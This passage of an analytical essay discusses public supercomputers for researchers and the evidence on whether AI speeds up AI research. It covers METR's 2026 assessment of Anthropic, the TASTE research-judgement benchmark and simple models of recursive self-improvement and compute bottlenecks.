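Public programmes can support researchers without a famous name or a product to sell. Since 2024, the US National Science Foundation has piloted the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models, partly supplied by companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Jupiter in Germany, partly funded by the European Union, has about 24,000 and also serves fields such as climate science. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100, so Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI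 was using at the end of 2025, and Jupiter about 1.4%.

Private donors also contribute. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports a pledge that averages $200 million a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The pledge also makes researchers more dependent on Nvidia.

Public supercomputers are still large enough to test new methods. The largest training run in the original transformer paper took 672 GPU-hours. Isambard-AI, one such machine, could repeat that run almost 200 times a day even if its chips were no faster than those used in 2017. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would occupy the whole machine for about three weeks.

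A public programme could therefore pay for much of the larger-scale validation that Patel considers essential. But public supercomputers usually divide their time among many projects. To test a possible successor to the transformer at that scale, the people who allocate the time would have to make hundreds of other researchers wait for an idea that will probably fail.

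## Can AI systems find the next methods themselves?

If AI systems can do research, new S-curves might start sooner, and someone with a neglected idea could test it without hiring a team of scarce experts. By late 2026, there was good evidence that AI speeds up work on existing methods, but much weaker evidence that it can pick out promising new ones.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research and development (R&D) at a frontier lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use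 of its models.

Anthropic shared data with METR on pretraining, RL and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR calls this access unprecedented in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline its requests.

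The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

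The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and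 that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question, but outsiders could have debated it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

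Anthropic's public wording hid how close its estimate was to a twofold speedup. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

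### Faster researchers or more chips?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

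Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, progress three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much labour. Some Anthropic staff gave figures as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought, so the agreement between the two numbers is weak support for either.

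Anthropic may have increased its experiment compute faster than its earlier trend. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that once researchers become more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them proportionally more compute. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and AI's share falls from 80% to 44%.

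That calculation assumes that Anthropic can keep getting chips at about the same cost. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. One could also credit AI with the extra chips, since they were worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster. Either way, Anthropic could not have accelerated as much through clever software alone.

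Data on how labs divide their compute would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish such figures. But during METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between capabilities and safety.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by holding the task fixed. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models were released about four months apart. The experiment was a small pilot with one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

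Counts of output are less reliable. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Can AI tell a good idea from a bad one?

According to Barlark, one researcher whom METR interviewed said that ideas and compute had replaced code as the limits. If so, finding the next method would depend on how well AI can choose what to try.

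The most direct test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which uses proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs of proposals that remained, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

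Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing on 60% of the 92 pairs. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so that result may be no better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models at other work. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably, and they think future models could catch up with people.

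Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That might be easy to correct. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work.

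Other tests had similar results. Hong's evaluation at Epoch AI found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and chose their own output over better human work. However, *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that collects such measurements, reports that in April 2026 AI beat people at choosing the next research step 64% of the time. But this is a much smaller decision than choosing which project to pursue.

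Poor judgement about which proposals to test matters less when each test is quick and uses little compute. Suppose that one proposal in 100 would work, and that a judge sorts proposals into good and bad. If the judge is right 60% of the time, one in 67 of the proposals it marks good will work, compared with one in 31 if it is right 77% of the time. The weaker judge therefore needs about twice as many tests per discovery, which matters little for an experiment that takes an hour on one chip but a great deal for a training run that takes a month on thousands.

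AI has done best where ideas are easy to test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for production chips. In both cases, a program can score each candidate, so little effort is wasted on bad ideas.

Mathematics offers even better conditions, because a computer can check a proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by AI, many with versions in the proof-checking language Lean. They also cite an AI-constructed proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI can therefore find new results where they are easy to check. A successor to the transformer is harder to find this way, since its advantage may not appear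 until someone trains it at considerable scale.

### When research speeds itself up

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop in two steps: people and AI systems improve the efficiency of algorithms, and more efficient algorithms, together with training compute, make AI more capable. A simple version of the first step is

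growth rate of A = k · E^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is research effort and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

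| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 19% shorter | 2.6 months |
| 0 | The same | 6 months |
| −0.3 | 23% longer | 13.8 months |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, which no real process can do. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when the frictions would set in.

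*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the acceleration self-sustaining if AI can produce it without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. METR's assessment can't show whether Anthropic has reached that point, because those inputs were also growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a number like an epidemic's reproduction number, which shows whether cases will multiply. A doubled pace of progress doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because more productive research can raise the pace without moving that number above 1.

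People can also limit how fast the loop runs. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still had to do the remaining 10%, research could go at most ten times as fast. Choosing the research direction could easily be part of that 10%.

The other constraint is compute for experiments, and its effect depends on how well labour can replace it. With compute held constant, three standard assumptions give very different speeds of research:

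| Research labour | Labour easily replaces compute | Cotra's square-root model | Labour needs compute to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 times | 5 times | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |

In the last column research never becomes more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers the lab runs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace compute in AI research. Using one version of their model, they found that the two can replace each other. Using another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that each is of little use without the other. The data can't settle the question because they cover only four companies, over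 a decade in which people did nearly all the research.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The warning deserves weight because informed forecasters had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Still, the extrapolation requires λ to be well above β, and the published evidence doesn't establish which is larger.

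### Who gets the AI researchers?

Labs used to be able to hire only as many experts as they could find. Now they can also use computing power to run AI systems that do research, and the frontier labs already have well over a third of the world's supply of computing power. They also use their strongest models before anyone else can. If AI's judgement stays poor, these labs' advantage grows, because making up for bad guesses requires more experiments and therefore more computing power.

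Falling prices help researchers outside the frontier labs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A university group could eventually afford the amount of automated research that only a frontier lab can pay for now. The frontier labs would have newer models by then, but having someone try a neglected research path matters more than having the newest model to try it with.

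AI may be especially useful for research directions that lost the hardware lottery. An unusual design often looks slow partly because nobody has written fast code for it, and speeding up code is the kind of well-specified task that current models do well. Participants in METR's pilot worked on a version of this task. A small team with rented AI agents could give an unfamiliar architecture a fairer comparison with the transformer than it would have had in 2023, though the architecture would still lack a chip designed for it.

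Renting AI models leaves outsiders dependent on the frontier labs, which can raise their prices or withdraw a model. Open models remove that dependence but are somewhat weaker. If a thousand small teams ask the same few models what to try, they may all get similar suggestions. Trammell's point about duplicated research applies fully here, because copies of one model are more alike than any two human teams.

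Sharing results would help the field as a whole more than it would help any single lab. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if none of its members is. Frontier labs have an incentive to keep their results secret, and Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid speeding up its rivals. Secrecy may slow the whole field, but it leaves the largest labs best placed to accelerate on their own.

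Even a lab with ten thousand AI researchers has to decide which of their experiments get chips, so cheap research labour doesn't remove the pressures of the race either. The cost of coming up with an idea and writing the code has fallen much faster than the cost of testing it at scale.
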